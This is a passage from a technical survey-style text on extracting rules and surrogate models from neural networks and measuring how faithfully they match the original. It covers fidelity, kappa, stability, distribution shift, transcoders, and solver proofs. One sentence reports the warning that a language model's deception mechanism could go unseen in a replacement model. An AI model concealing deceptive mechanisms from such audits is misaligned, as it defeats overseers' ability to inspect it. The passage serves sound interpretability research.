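Expected agreement is how often the rules and the network would agree if each answered at random, keeping its overall proportion of each answer. Here the network returns "okay" 95% of the time and the rules 96%, so expected agreement is 0.95 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.04, or 91.4%. Observed agreement is 98%, so kappa is (98 − 91.4) / (100 − 91.4), or 0.77. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

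| Surrogate | Fidelity | Where the network returns "okay" | Where it returns "disease" | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "okay" | 95% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| "Disease" for a random 5% of patients | 90.5% | 95% | 5% | 0 |
| Extracted rules | 98% | 99.5% | 70% | 0.77 |

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, recommends kappa for checking whether two people interpret an explanation in the same way. Kappa works equally well for comparing a network with its surrogate, but it depends on how common the classes are, so it doesn't replace the figures for each class. If the network returned "disease" for only 1% of patients and the rules kept the same agreement in each class, fidelity would rise to 99.2% while kappa would fall to 0.63.

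When a surrogate replaces part of a language model, the natural baseline is the model with that part deleted, as in the tests of attention-head programs described earlier. Deleting the part raises the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, and Barez and colleagues define loss recovery as the share of that increase that the surrogate avoids. If the loss is 3.0 originally, 5.0 with the part deleted and 3.4 with the surrogate, loss recovery is (5.0 − 3.4) / (5.0 − 3.0), or 80%.

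The score depends heavily on how researchers delete the part. They may replace its activations with their average or set them to zero, which can raise the loss more. If zeroing raised the loss to 11.0, the same surrogate would score 95%. Loss recovery figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same kind of deletion.

### Different rules with equal fidelity

Extracting rules from the same network twice can give different rules that are equally faithful. For Craven's five-input network, the rules "if x1 and x2, then 1", "if x1 and x3, then 1" and "if x1 and not x5, then 1" each have a fidelity of 87.5% when all inputs are equally likely, yet any two of them give different outputs on a quarter of all inputs. In general, two surrogates that each disagree with the network on a share e of inputs can disagree with each other on a share of up to 2e.

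When a method is limited to two conditions, there is no good reason for it to return one of these rules over another, so the random sample of queries determines the result. Decision trees are especially prone to this, because a different test at the root changes everything below it. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, warn that what people learn from many extracted trees may depend more on the sampled inputs than on the model. To prevent this, they keep generating inputs at each node until the leading test would very probably rank first again on a fresh sample.

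Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, extend the idea to rule lists and formulas. They group candidate surrogates by structure, so that trees using the same features at the same nodes count as one even if their thresholds differ. They then estimate how many queries it would take for the best structure to win reliably:

n > 2z²σ² / d²

Here d is the gap between two candidates' average losses, σ² is the variance of the difference in their losses on a single input, and z is 1.645 for a 5% risk of a reversal. If the loss counts disagreements with the network, d is the gap in fidelity. If two trees have fidelities of 94.0% and 93.5%, and on 5% of inputs exactly one of them matches the network, choosing between them reliably takes about 10,800 queries. If the gap were 0.05 percentage points instead of 0.5, it would take over a million.

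No number of queries is enough to resolve an exact tie, like the one between the three rules above. Both methods therefore stop at a maximum sample size and return whichever candidate is ahead, so they can't guarantee a stable result.

Measurements of real trees show that more queries help, but slowly. In Bastani and colleagues' diabetes test, using ten times as many samples raised the share of matching nodes only from 52% to 67%, and from 22% to 25% for born-again trees.

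However, comparing trees node by node can exaggerate their differences. A tree that tests x1 and then x2 divides the inputs into the same four groups as one that tests x2 and then x1. If both trees give each group the same label, they agree on every input, even though no corresponding nodes match. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (2023) instead uses the Rand index, the share of pairs of inputs that both trees put in the same leaf or both put in different leaves. The index is 1 for these two trees, but a reader who assumed that the test at the root was the most important would draw different conclusions from them.

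How much it matters if repeated extractions give different rules depends on what the rules are for. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker point out that if a tree replaces the model, the path through the tree is the reason for each decision, even if chance partly determined the tree's structure. If the tree is meant to explain the model, another extraction should give the same explanation. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes an advantage of the related Rashomon effect, in which many models predict about equally well while relying on different features. Someone who needs a good predictor can pick the simplest or fairest, but someone explaining a particular network doesn't have that freedom. Many surrogates can also reach the same fidelity score, so a high score on an audit sample doesn't rule out that someone picked the surrogate that makes the network look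 best.

### Matching outputs and matching steps

Even a stable surrogate with perfect fidelity may reach its answers differently from the network. Palumbo and colleagues set out four axioms for checking the intermediate steps. They divide the network into consecutive components and require the interpretation, a readable program, to have the same number of components. The network's internal states are lists of numbers and the program's are symbols, so the researcher must also supply translations in both directions. Each axiom must hold with probability at least 1 − ε on inputs from a stated distribution.

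| | One component at a time | All components up to that point |
|---|---|---|
| Internal states | Component equivalence: given the network's own previous state, the program's next state matches the network's | Prefix equivalence: starting from the input, the program's state matches the network's |
| Final output | Component replaceability: swapping in one component of the program leaves the network's output unchanged | Prefix replaceability: swapping in all the program's components so far leaves the output unchanged |

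The right-hand column is necessary because errors can add up across components, as they can in layer-by-layer extraction.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true or false to its variables makes it true. Each formula joined ten clauses such as "x0 or not x2" and had at most five variables, so there are at most 32 combinations to try. In their interpretation, the first block turns the formula into a list of clauses, and 34 neurons in the second block check whether various combinations make the formula true. The network outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is on.

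Each neuron has two descriptions. The simpler one is a list of combinations, and it predicts that the neuron is on if any of them holds. The other is a decision tree, which can also represent combinations that tend to switch the neuron off. The table gives 95% upper bounds on the error rates.

| Test | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| On/off states of the 34 neurons do not match | 30.9% | 18.2% |
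| Final output does not match | 0.29% | 1.28% |

The simple lists are the better surrogate if judged only by fidelity, even though they are wrong about the neurons much more often. This is probably because, in the last step, mistakes about other neurons cannot change the answer once one neuron is correctly on. The test of the neurons is also strict, because a single wrong neuron among the 34 counts as a mismatch.

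The results depend on the translations too. The program's clauses matched the network's on all 80,000 test formulas, but only when "x0 or x1" and "x1 or x0" counted as the same clause. When order counted, the bound on the error was 85%. Order makes no logical difference, so ignoring it is reasonable. But when the researchers replaced the network's activations after the first block with standard ones for the same clauses, the bound on changed outputs was 4.2%. The activations therefore contain something that the network uses and the list of clauses omits.

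The researchers' treatment of active neurons is more questionable. They count a neuron as on when its activation exceeds 0.5, but set active neurons to 2 when writing the program's predictions back into the network. Without this increase, the bound on changed outputs rose to 13.5% for the lists and 24.9% for the trees. In a second study, of a network that adds numbers modulo 113, the bound for one internal step was 0.03% when states with the same later effects counted as equal, but 100% when the researchers rounded the states to one decimal place. A claim that an interpretation satisfies the axioms is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how values were translated between the network and the program, and which states counted as equal.

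### Replacement models for language models

To study large language models, researchers often use a sparse replacement model built from transcoders. A transcoder learns to reproduce a feedforward layer's output from that layer's input. It has very many features, but only a few are active at once, and ideally each stands for something a person can recognise. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of later layers.

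Barez and colleagues describe the proxy fidelity problem. A replacement may reproduce the original model's behaviour by a different mechanism, so researchers who study the replacement may find features and circuits that the original does not have.

The best-known agreement rate comes from Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which replaced the feedforward layers of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder. With the largest transcoder, which had 10 million features, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original model on 50% of prompts. This is far better than chance, since the model chooses among thousands of tokens.

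Ameisen and colleagues kept only tokens that the model predicted with less than 80% confidence, which probably lowered the 50% figure. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), which replaces a model's final layer with a sparse reconstruction, found in a test on Qwen that the top token stayed the same more often when it had a large lead over the runner-up. Ameisen and colleagues also kept only tokens that the model predicted correctly, so their figure doesn't show whether the replacement reproduces the model's mistakes.

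To study a single prompt, they froze the model's attention patterns and normalisation and added corrections for the remaining errors. The replacement then matched the model exactly by construction, which they acknowledge doesn't guarantee that the mechanisms are the same. To compare mechanisms, they made the same change inside both models and measured the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

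Some published scores are easy to mistake for agreement rates. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library, reports a replacement score of 0.8 and a completeness score of 0.95 for cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Both scores measure how much of the influence in a graph of the computation comes from features rather than error corrections. Neither measures how often the replacement gives the same answer as the model.

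*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) raises doubts about what many transcoder features represent. It compares transcoders with a simpler replacement that keeps only a layer's most active neurons. Ameisen and colleagues had found that these neurons were worse than transcoders at both reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result at first, but adding one trained linear map after the neurons made them better than transcoders at preserving predictions, though still worse at reconstruction. A transcoder can therefore improve its reconstruction score by capturing details that don't affect the model's predictions.

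Another test compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the original layer, which describe how the output of each responds to small changes in its input. Their alignment was only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Features that closely matched a single neuron accounted for nearly all of this, and the other features on their own reached about 0.05. The test covers only small changes, so the transcoder might do better or worse under larger interventions.

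The features were also unstable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random starting point, and counted the features that had a close match in the other run:

| Features in the transcoder | Features that recur | Share of all activations |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 29.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 13.7% |

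Making the transcoder about 30 times larger only slightly more than doubled the number of features that recurred across runs. At every size, more than 45% of the recurring features matched single neurons, which researchers could have studied without training a transcoder. A feature that appears in only one run may still help describe the model, but there is little reason to treat it as part of the model's mechanism without further evidence.

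Barez and colleagues warn of a safety risk in relying on replacement models. The original model may have a mechanism that produces deception even if researchers search the replacement and find none. They suggest testing replacements with interchange interventions, which copy an internal value from one input's computation into another's and check whether both models respond the same way. They also propose looking for a theorem that bounds how much the two models' internal computations can differ for a given reconstruction error.

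## Testing agreement on inputs unlike the training data

A fidelity score measures how well the extracted rules match the network only on inputs from the same distribution as the test set. In use, the inputs may come from a different distribution. For example, a hospital may start to admit older patients, programmers may switch languages, or a controller's own actions may lead it into new situations. The rules may match the network just as well on these new inputs or hardly at all, and the original score alone isn't enough to determine which.

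*Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) gives an extreme example. A network outputs 1 when x2 is at least zero and ignores x1, while the extracted rule outputs 1 when x1 is at least zero and ignores x2. The rule uses the wrong input, but its fidelity is 100% as long as x1 and x2 are always equal. If they become independent and each is negative half the time, fidelity falls to 50%, the same as random guessing.

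### How far fidelity can fall

The possible fall depends on how much more common the counterexamples become. For an input x, the density ratio w(x) is its probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. The new disagreement rate is the total new probability of all counterexamples, and each one's new probability is w(x) times its old probability. Replacing every ratio with the largest gives a bound:

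new disagreement rate ≤ largest density ratio × old disagreement rate

Suppose the rules disagree with the network on every input in one region and agree everywhere else. If the region holds 2% of the old inputs, fidelity is 98%. If it holds 40% of the new inputs, fidelity is 60%, although neither the rules nor the network has changed. If the mix of inputs within the region stays the same, each one has become 20 times as common. The bound on disagreement is then 20 × 2% = 40%, which equals the actual disagreement on the new inputs. With a ratio of 50, the bound would be 100% and would not rule out any level of disagreement.

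Even a test that finds no disagreements may guarantee little about inputs unlike the training data. If the rules and the network agree on all 3,000 test cases drawn from the same distribution as the training data, their disagreement rate on that distribution is at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence. If every input is at most 20 times as likely in the new distribution as in the old one, the limit for the new distribution is 2%. If that ratio can reach 1,000, the calculated limit is 100%, so the test no longer provides a useful limit.

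For inputs that had zero probability under the old distribution, the ratio is infinite and gives no bound. The rules could contradict the network on every such input and still score perfectly on the old data. The drop in fidelity is limited only by how common these inputs are. If they make up 5% of the new inputs and the other 95% follow the old distribution, fidelity can fall by at most 5 percentage points.

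Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a more general limit of this kind. When the inputs change, the disagreement rate between two models cannot change by more than the largest change for any pair of models in the same class. In the example with the 2% region, this limit is 38 points, exactly the fall in agreement. Researchers can estimate the limit from unlabelled inputs by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, since many disagreements could appear in a region that separates them well. But the class has to include the network, so the training must search over very complicated regions. If it misses the region that best separates the inputs, the estimate will be too low.

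Fidelity doesn't always collapse when the ratio of new to old probability density has no upper limit. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri point out in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* that the ratio is unbounded even for two normal distributions with the same standard deviation but different means. For example, if a single normally distributed input has a standard deviation of 1 and its mean moves from 0 to 1, the ratio is e^(x − 0.5), which grows without limit as x increases. If the rules and the network disagreed on 2% of old inputs, fidelity falls most when all the disagreements are in the top 2% of old inputs, above about 2.05. About 15% of new inputs are above that value, so fidelity can fall from 98% to about 85% but no further.

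One can also reuse the old test cases to estimate the new fidelity, by counting each disagreement w(x) times. The estimate is right on average but can be very imprecise. In the example with the 2% region, 1,000 old cases include about 20 from the region, and each counts 20 times. The standard error is almost 9 percentage points, the same as from testing about 31 new inputs directly. Cortes and colleagues describe a worse example, in which the new distribution has the same centre as the old one but is ten times as wide, so a few extreme cases outweigh all the rest.

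In practice, the density ratio must also be estimated. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much existing work assumes that the ratio either has an upper limit or is known exactly. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) cites evidence that corrections based on the ratio can be fragile even when the shift seems minor.

Once new inputs are available, anyone with access to the network can measure fidelity directly by running the network and the extracted rules on them and counting the disagreements. Predicting fidelity before the inputs shift is harder, and researchers have to construct their own shifts to do it.

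### Simplified transformers on new brackets and new languages

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers and compared them with simplified versions on inputs chosen to be unlike the training data. Researchers often make such simplifications before describing a network, though the simplified versions are not yet rules.

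The main task was to predict closing brackets in nested sequences with 20 types of bracket. The training set had 200,000 sequences, nested up to ten levels deep. Each transformer had two layers with one attention head each. The first layer appeared to work out how deeply nested each position was, and the second used that depth to find the most recent bracket still open. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second head, which compares a list of numbers at the current position (the query) with a list at each earlier position (the key) and attends most to the best match. They tried three methods:

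- Singular value decomposition finds the directions in which the keys and queries vary most, and discards the others.
- Clustering replaces each key and query with the centre of the nearest cluster, much as early methods for extracting automata grouped hidden states.
- One-hot attention leaves the keys and queries alone but puts all the attention on the best match.

The first two methods depend on data, and the researchers fitted them to 1,000 training sequences.

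A simplified model that kept only four of the original's 32 dimensions made almost the same predictions as the original on sequences whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often differed from it. Simplifying the model by clustering produced a similar gap. The simplified models often attended to a position an even number of steps from the correct one. They preserved whether the nesting depth was odd or even, which varies strongly in the data, but lost some finer information about depth.

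However, the gap on new patterns is not clear evidence of a distribution shift. Ten pairs of brackets can form 16,796 patterns, and longer sequences have far more, so a fresh random sample from the training distribution contains almost only new patterns. Friedman and colleagues report that such a sample gave nearly the same results as long sequences with new patterns. The "familiar" test set was unusual because it contained only sequences of at most 30 symbols. An ordinary held-out test would therefore have shown the same gap.

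Deeper nesting is a real shift from the training data. On sequences up to 20 levels deep, the original network predicted about 75% of the closing brackets correctly. A version with eight dimensions got some cases wrong at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right. A version with one-hot attention, which had matched the original on every other test, was slightly more accurate than the original here. The original often attended most to the correct bracket but also gave some attention to others, and one-hot attention removes that extra attention. Someone studying the simplified versions would therefore misjudge how well the network handles deep nesting, underestimating it from the eight-dimensional version and overestimating it from the one-hot version.

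Friedman and colleagues suggest that the network represents greater depths partly in directions that barely vary in the training data, so the decomposition discards them. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) addresses a similar problem by bounding the distance between the main directions of a network's activations on familiar data and those on new data. The distance is at most 2/γ times the change in the activations' second moments, which record how strongly each direction is active and which directions are active together. Here γ is the gap in strength between the weakest direction kept and the strongest one dropped. If that gap is small, even a slight shift in the data can change which directions are strongest. The bound applies to directions inside the network, so it doesn't directly limit how often outputs disagree.

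Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character in Java functions, then simplified one attention head at a time. When the original model predicted a character correctly, the simplified model matched it less often in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java. The gap was largest for tasks that require exact matching, such as closing a bracket or repeating a name used earlier. Reducing one head from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. This head seemed to find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it.

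More deeply nested Java functions produced no visible gap, perhaps because nearby text often shows which bracket comes next. A test on translating simple instructions into commands, where a familiar verb appeared in new combinations, also produced none. Unfamiliar inputs therefore cause disagreement only when the network needs information on them that the simplification could discard without harm on the old inputs.

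### Rules for patients with extreme values

Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, extracted rules from networks trained on medical data and tested the rules and the networks on patients with more extreme measurements. They separated patients whose continuous measurements all lay in the middle of the distribution from those with extreme values. The middle group held 80%, 90% or 95% of the data. They trained a small network, with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, on this group only.

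A genetic algorithm then evolved the rules. It started with 100 rule sets, scored each by how often its output matched the network's, and combined and altered the better ones for 200 generations. The algorithm therefore selected for fidelity, but the published results are accuracies. These must be measured against the true labels, because the network's own score is usually below 1, and it would always be 1 if measured against the network's own outputs.

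The two accuracies still limit the possible fidelity, as explained earlier. The table gives these limits for the 80% split.

| Patients | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Possible fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, middle | 100% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Breast cancer, tails | 75.9% | 90.9% | 66.8–85.0% |
| Heart disease, middle | 88.8% | 90.0% | 78.8–98.8% |
| Heart disease, tails | 77.7% | 82.9% | 60.6–94.8% |
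| Diabetes, middle | 74.9% | 72.0% | 46.9–97.1% |
| Diabetes, tails | 69.2% | 70.0% | 39.2–99.2% |

The breast cancer network made no mistakes in the middle group, so the rules' fidelity there equals their accuracy, 94.7%. In the tails, fidelity was between about 67% and 85%, a fall of at least 9.7 points. These limits hold even though the accuracies are averages over ten runs. For the other datasets and splits, the ranges for the two groups overlap, so we can't tell from the accuracies whether fidelity fell. Counting how often the rules and the network disagreed would have shown this without any new data.

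Kodavanti and colleagues emphasise that in seven of the nine comparisons the rules were more accurate than the network in the tails. They infer that the rules had captured underlying principles of the data, which still held for extreme values, while the network had fitted details of the middle group.

The results give this reading some support, but most of the advantage may come from using simple rules at all. Kodavanti and colleagues also evolved rules directly from the true labels, without a network. On the breast cancer tails, these rules were 89.2% accurate, which is 13.3 points better than the network. The extracted rules beat the network by 15 points. Learning from the network seemed to help a little, since the extracted rules were more accurate than the direct ones in eight of the nine tail comparisons. When evolution also favoured short rule sets, the breast cancer rules were 92.5%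 accurate in the tails with an average of only 1.5 conditions, so the "principle" they express is little more than one or two thresholds. Comparing the rules with a model that always gives the most common class in the tails would show how much those thresholds contribute.

The network was more accurate than the rules in two of the nine tail comparisons, both with 95% of the data in the middle group. It scored 98.7% on the breast cancer tails, against 93.3% for the rules, and 71.7% on the diabetes tails, against 70.8%.

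The rules' higher accuracy on unusual patients is an advantage if they will replace the network, but it makes them a misleading explanation of the network where the network is weakest. At the 80% split, the breast cancer network misclassified 24.1% of tail patients and the rules misclassified 9.1%, so the rules could reproduce at most 38% of the network's mistakes on those patients. A doctor reading the rules would conclude that the network handles extreme values much better than it does.

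### When fidelity holds and accuracy changes

Fidelity can also stay the same while the relative accuracy of the network and its surrogate changes. Eshbaugh fitted linear surrogates to networks that predict quantities and measured fidelity by R².

On medical insurance costs, without distribution shift, the surrogate's fidelity to the network was 0.92. But the surrogate explained only 67% of the variation in actual costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for a linear model trained directly on the data.

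For Californian house prices, Eshbaugh trained on homes in the middle 80% of the income distribution and tested on the lowest and highest 10% as well. The table shows root-mean-square errors, so lower is better.

| Income group | Fidelity (R²) | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

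In the highest-income group, fidelity was the same as in the middle-income group, but the network's error was almost 80% larger and the surrogate became the better predictor. Monitoring fidelity alone would not have revealed this. In the lowest-income group, fidelity fell sharply while the network's accuracy hardly changed.

Eshbaugh attributes the low figure to the network's highly nonlinear behaviour in that group. R² may also be low because the network's outputs vary less there. If the surrogate typically differs from the network's output by 0.3, R² is 0.64 when the outputs have a standard deviation of 0.5, but only 0.31 when it is 0.36. Comparisons of R² between groups should therefore also include the typical size of this difference.

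### Fitting rules for the worst case

The simplest remedy is to collect inputs from the new distribution, label them with the network and extract the rules again. More data from the old distribution is not always enough. *Domain adaptation* (2012) proves that, in some settings, a learner that must choose its model from a predefined class needs data from the new distribution. Readable surrogates are usually chosen from such a class, for example small decision trees.

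When no new inputs exist yet, researchers can fit rules to a family of possible shifts in the inputs. ROPE, a method from Lakkaraju and colleagues, searches for the surrogate with the highest worst-case agreement across the family. Each shift changes a few features of every input by a limited amount. Finding the worst shift is hard, so ROPE uses a stricter goal that allows each input its own worst change.

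In their example of the network that uses x2, if x1 and x2 are both 0.1 and changes of up to 0.5 are allowed, lowering x2 to −0.4 changes the network's output but not that of a rule about x1, so the fitting procedure penalises the rule. The output of a rule about x2 would change too. Lakkaraju and colleagues prove that if the worst-case error averages at most ε, then changing one feature within the allowed range affects the two models' numerical outputs by amounts that differ by at most 2ε on average. A surrogate that relies on a substitute for the real feature can't meet this condition if the real feature matters.

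For rule sets, ROPE tests a random sample of changes instead of searching for the worst one, so it may miss a harmful change. It also counts a rule as wrong whenever a change alters the network's output, even if the changed input no longer meets the rule's conditions. In the example, the correct rule "if x2 is at least zero, then 1" is penalised at 0.1 because a change can move x2 to −0.4, where the network outputs 0. This shortcut makes the search easier but penalises correct rules near a boundary.

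Lakkaraju and colleagues tested ROPE on real shifts in data by extracting surrogates from a five-layer network using data from one US state, school district or county, then measuring fidelity on data from another. The baselines were MUSE, which extracts rule sets from the available data alone, and LIME and SHAP, which fit linear models around chosen inputs. The table gives fidelity on the original data, then on the shifted data.

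| Method | Bail | School records | Health records |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 75% → 59% | 66% → 51% | 79% → 61% |
| LIME | 79% → 64% | 68% → 57% | 81% → 69% |
| SHAP | 76% → 66% | 67% → 59% | 83% → 68% |
| ROPE, one rule set | 64% → 61% | 65% → 63% | 73% → 69% |
| ROPE, several rule sets | 82% → 77% | 73% → 71% | 84% → 78% |

ROPE's fidelity fell much less than that of the other methods on the shifted data. Lakkaraju and colleagues conclude that this robustness did not reduce fidelity on the original data, but that is true only of the version with several rule sets, each covering a different group of inputs. On the bail data, the fidelity of a single ROPE rule set was 11 points below MUSE's on the original inputs and only 2 points above it on the shifted ones. The tradeoff for a single rule set was much better on the school records.

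Part of each fall may be ordinary overfitting, because the first figure in each pair comes from the data used to build the surrogate. A held-out sample from the original state, district or county would show how much. ROPE again lost the least fidelity in further tests on artificial data, where the researchers changed the correlations, means or variances of the features.

Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, found that explanations can become unreliable when the input distribution shifts, even if the network's predictions stay correct. They train the network to have more stable explanations, which doesn't help when an existing network must be explained without retraining. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) builds a surrogate that can also handle graphs with weighted connections, and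 checks its agreement with the original network on ordinary unweighted graphs. That check can show whether the surrogate lost fidelity on familiar inputs, but its behavior on weighted graphs has to be tested separately.

### Synthetic queries and searches for disagreement

Query-based extraction can cover unfamiliar regions by generating inputs there. Lakkaraju and colleagues think this is why LIME and SHAP, which both query the network on altered inputs, lost less fidelity than MUSE. The three methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

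Synthetic queries can also make the rules worse on ordinary inputs. Kodavanti and colleagues repeated their experiment with random inputs, drawn from the full range of each feature and labelled by the network. For the breast cancer data at the 80% split, fidelity in the middle group fell from 94.7% to 92.7%, and the rules' accuracy in the tails fell from 90.9% to 86.7%. They suggest that the network behaves poorly where it had little training data, and that the rules now copied more of this behaviour. If so, the rules matched the network more closely in the tails even though their predictions there were less accurate. The accuracies can't confirm this explanation, because they are consistent with any fidelity in the tails from 62.6% to 89.2%, which overlaps with the earlier range. Craven's uniform sampling also lowered fidelity on familiar data for three of six datasets, and nobody measured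 whether it raised fidelity elsewhere.

A deliberate search can find disagreements with far fewer queries. For example, Craven's five-input network and the rule "if x1 and x2, then 1" agree whenever x3 and x5 are equal. A search can start from a familiar input where x1 and x2 are true and the rest are false, for which both output 1. Changing one feature at a time gives five new inputs, and the network and rule agree on four of them. The other input, which turns on x5, could not appear in any test on familiar data. It lowers the network's sum from 1 to −3, so the network outputs 0 while the rule still outputs 1.

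Someone then has to judge whether the counterexample matters. If x3 and x5 record the same fact, the input may be impossible and the correction pointless, but the correction could be essential if they only happened to match in the training data.

The best evidence for searching is Weiss and colleagues' work on automata, described earlier, in which a search found counterexamples that random testing missed. But a search doesn't produce a fidelity figure, because it selects inputs that are likely to cause disagreement. Even if it finds many counterexamples, they may be rare among all inputs, and it can rule out counterexamples only if it covers every possible input.

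### Refusing to answer

A surrogate can also give no answer when an input is too different from the data used to fit it. In the example with the 2% region, rules that give no answer for any input in the region would answer 60% of the new inputs and agree with the network on all of them. Researchers therefore have to report fidelity on answered inputs together with the share answered, since rules can reach higher fidelity by answering fewer inputs.

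The density-ratio bound also becomes useful again if the rules can refuse to answer. Suppose the rules disagree with the network on 2% of the old inputs, and they refuse any input that is more than five times as common in the new data as in the old. Then they contradict the network on at most 10% of all new inputs, however large the density ratio is on the inputs they refuse. If the rules answer 60% of the new inputs, at most one in six of their answers contradicts the network.

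Few rule sets default to giving no answer. Those of Kodavanti and colleagues end with a rule that applies whenever no other does, so they always give an answer. ROPE's rule sets can leave an input uncovered, but the procedure favors sets that cover as many inputs as possible. Whether a rule covers an input is also a poor test of whether the input resembles the training data. The condition "age at least 45" covers a patient of 110, even if nobody in the data was over 80.

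Limiting every feature to the range seen in the data would catch that patient but miss unfamiliar combinations of ordinary values. In Craven's network, x3 true and x5 false are each common, but their combination is new. Detecting it requires a model of how the features vary together, and the rules would then reject the right inputs only if that model is accurate where it has the least data.

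## Proving that the rules match the network

Sampling can show that the rules and the network rarely disagree, but not that they never do. A proof has to cover every input in a specified domain. Solvers can produce such proofs for small networks and for parts of larger ones.

### Asking a solver for a counterexample

The usual method is to write the network, the rules and the domain as one set of constraints, and add the constraint that the two outputs differ. A solver searches for values that satisfy all the constraints. Any solution it finds is a counterexample. If it proves that no solution exists, the rules and the network are functionally equivalent on the domain. The solver may also run out of time or return "unknown", in which case equivalence is neither proved nor disproved.

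*On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2022) sets out this method for comparing two networks, and it works the same way if a set of rules replaces one of them. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver handles logic and arithmetic together. Each ReLU becomes a choice between two cases, on or off.

Take the small network from the discussion of exact trees, which outputs 1 when max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2 − x1) exceeds 1. Suppose someone has extracted the rule "if x1 − x2 > 1, then 1; otherwise 0", and declares a domain in which both inputs lie between 0 and 3. The solver considers two cases:

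- If x1 is at least x2, the network's sum is x1 − x2. The rule tests the same quantity, so the two can't differ.
- If x1 is less than x2, the sum is x2 − x1, and the rule always outputs 0. They differ whenever x2 − x1 exceeds 1, for example at x1 = 0 and x2 = 2.

The second case gives a counterexample. Adding the rule "if x2 − x1 > 1, then 1" removes the counterexample, and the solver can then prove equivalence on the whole domain. The original rule is also provably equivalent to the network on the smaller domain where x1 is at least x2, so a claim of equivalence needs to specify the domain.

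Exact equality is often too strict for networks that output quantities, so Eleftheriadis and colleagues also define approximate equivalence, in which the outputs differ by less than ε on every input. These differences can add up across several comparisons. If rules stay within 0.1 of a small network, and the small network within 0.1 of a large one, the rules may be almost 0.2 away from the large one. For classifiers, it is enough that the two models always rank the same class first.

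The method has two practical limits. Most SMT solvers can't handle the exponentials in sigmoid and softmax functions, so researchers replace them with piecewise linear versions, which changes the network. The number of cases the solver has to check can also double with every ReLU. Eleftheriadis and colleagues report that their encoding did not scale to ordinary networks for recognising handwritten digits.

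### Validity interval analysis

Rule extraction had a method of proof long before these solvers. Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, described validity interval analysis in 1994. It gives every unit an interval that its activation must lie in, and proves a rule by showing that the opposite conclusion is impossible. To check "if the input is in this box, then the class is C", it takes these steps:

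1. Set the input intervals to the rule's conditions, and set the output interval to the values that would mean "not C".
2. Work forwards. For each unit, find the smallest and largest activation that the previous layer's intervals allow, and tighten the unit's interval to match.
3. Work backwards. For each unit in the earlier layer, find the smallest and largest activation compatible with the intervals in the later layer, and tighten again.
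4. Repeat until an interval becomes empty or nothing changes.

An empty interval means no input in the box can produce "not C", so the rule is correct. Steps 2 and 3 use linear programming, a standard technique for maximising or minimising a weighted sum under linear constraints.

Craven's five-input network outputs 1 when 6·x1 + 4·x2 + 4·x3 − 4·x5 − 9 is greater than zero. The rule "if x1 and x2 and not x5, then 1" applies when x1 and x2 are 1 and x5 is 0. As x3 ranges from 0 to 1, the sum then lies between 1 and 5. An output of 0 would require a sum of at most zero, so the rule is proved.

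For the rule "if x1 and x2, then 1", x5 is also free, and the sum ranges from −3 to 5. The proof fails because the sum can be zero or less. Working backwards, we find that this requires x5 to exceed x3 by at least 0.25, which limits x5 to between 0.25 and 1 and x3 to between 0 and 0.75. Since inputs can only be 0 or 1, the counterexamples are the inputs where x1, x2 and x5 are 1 and x3 is 0.

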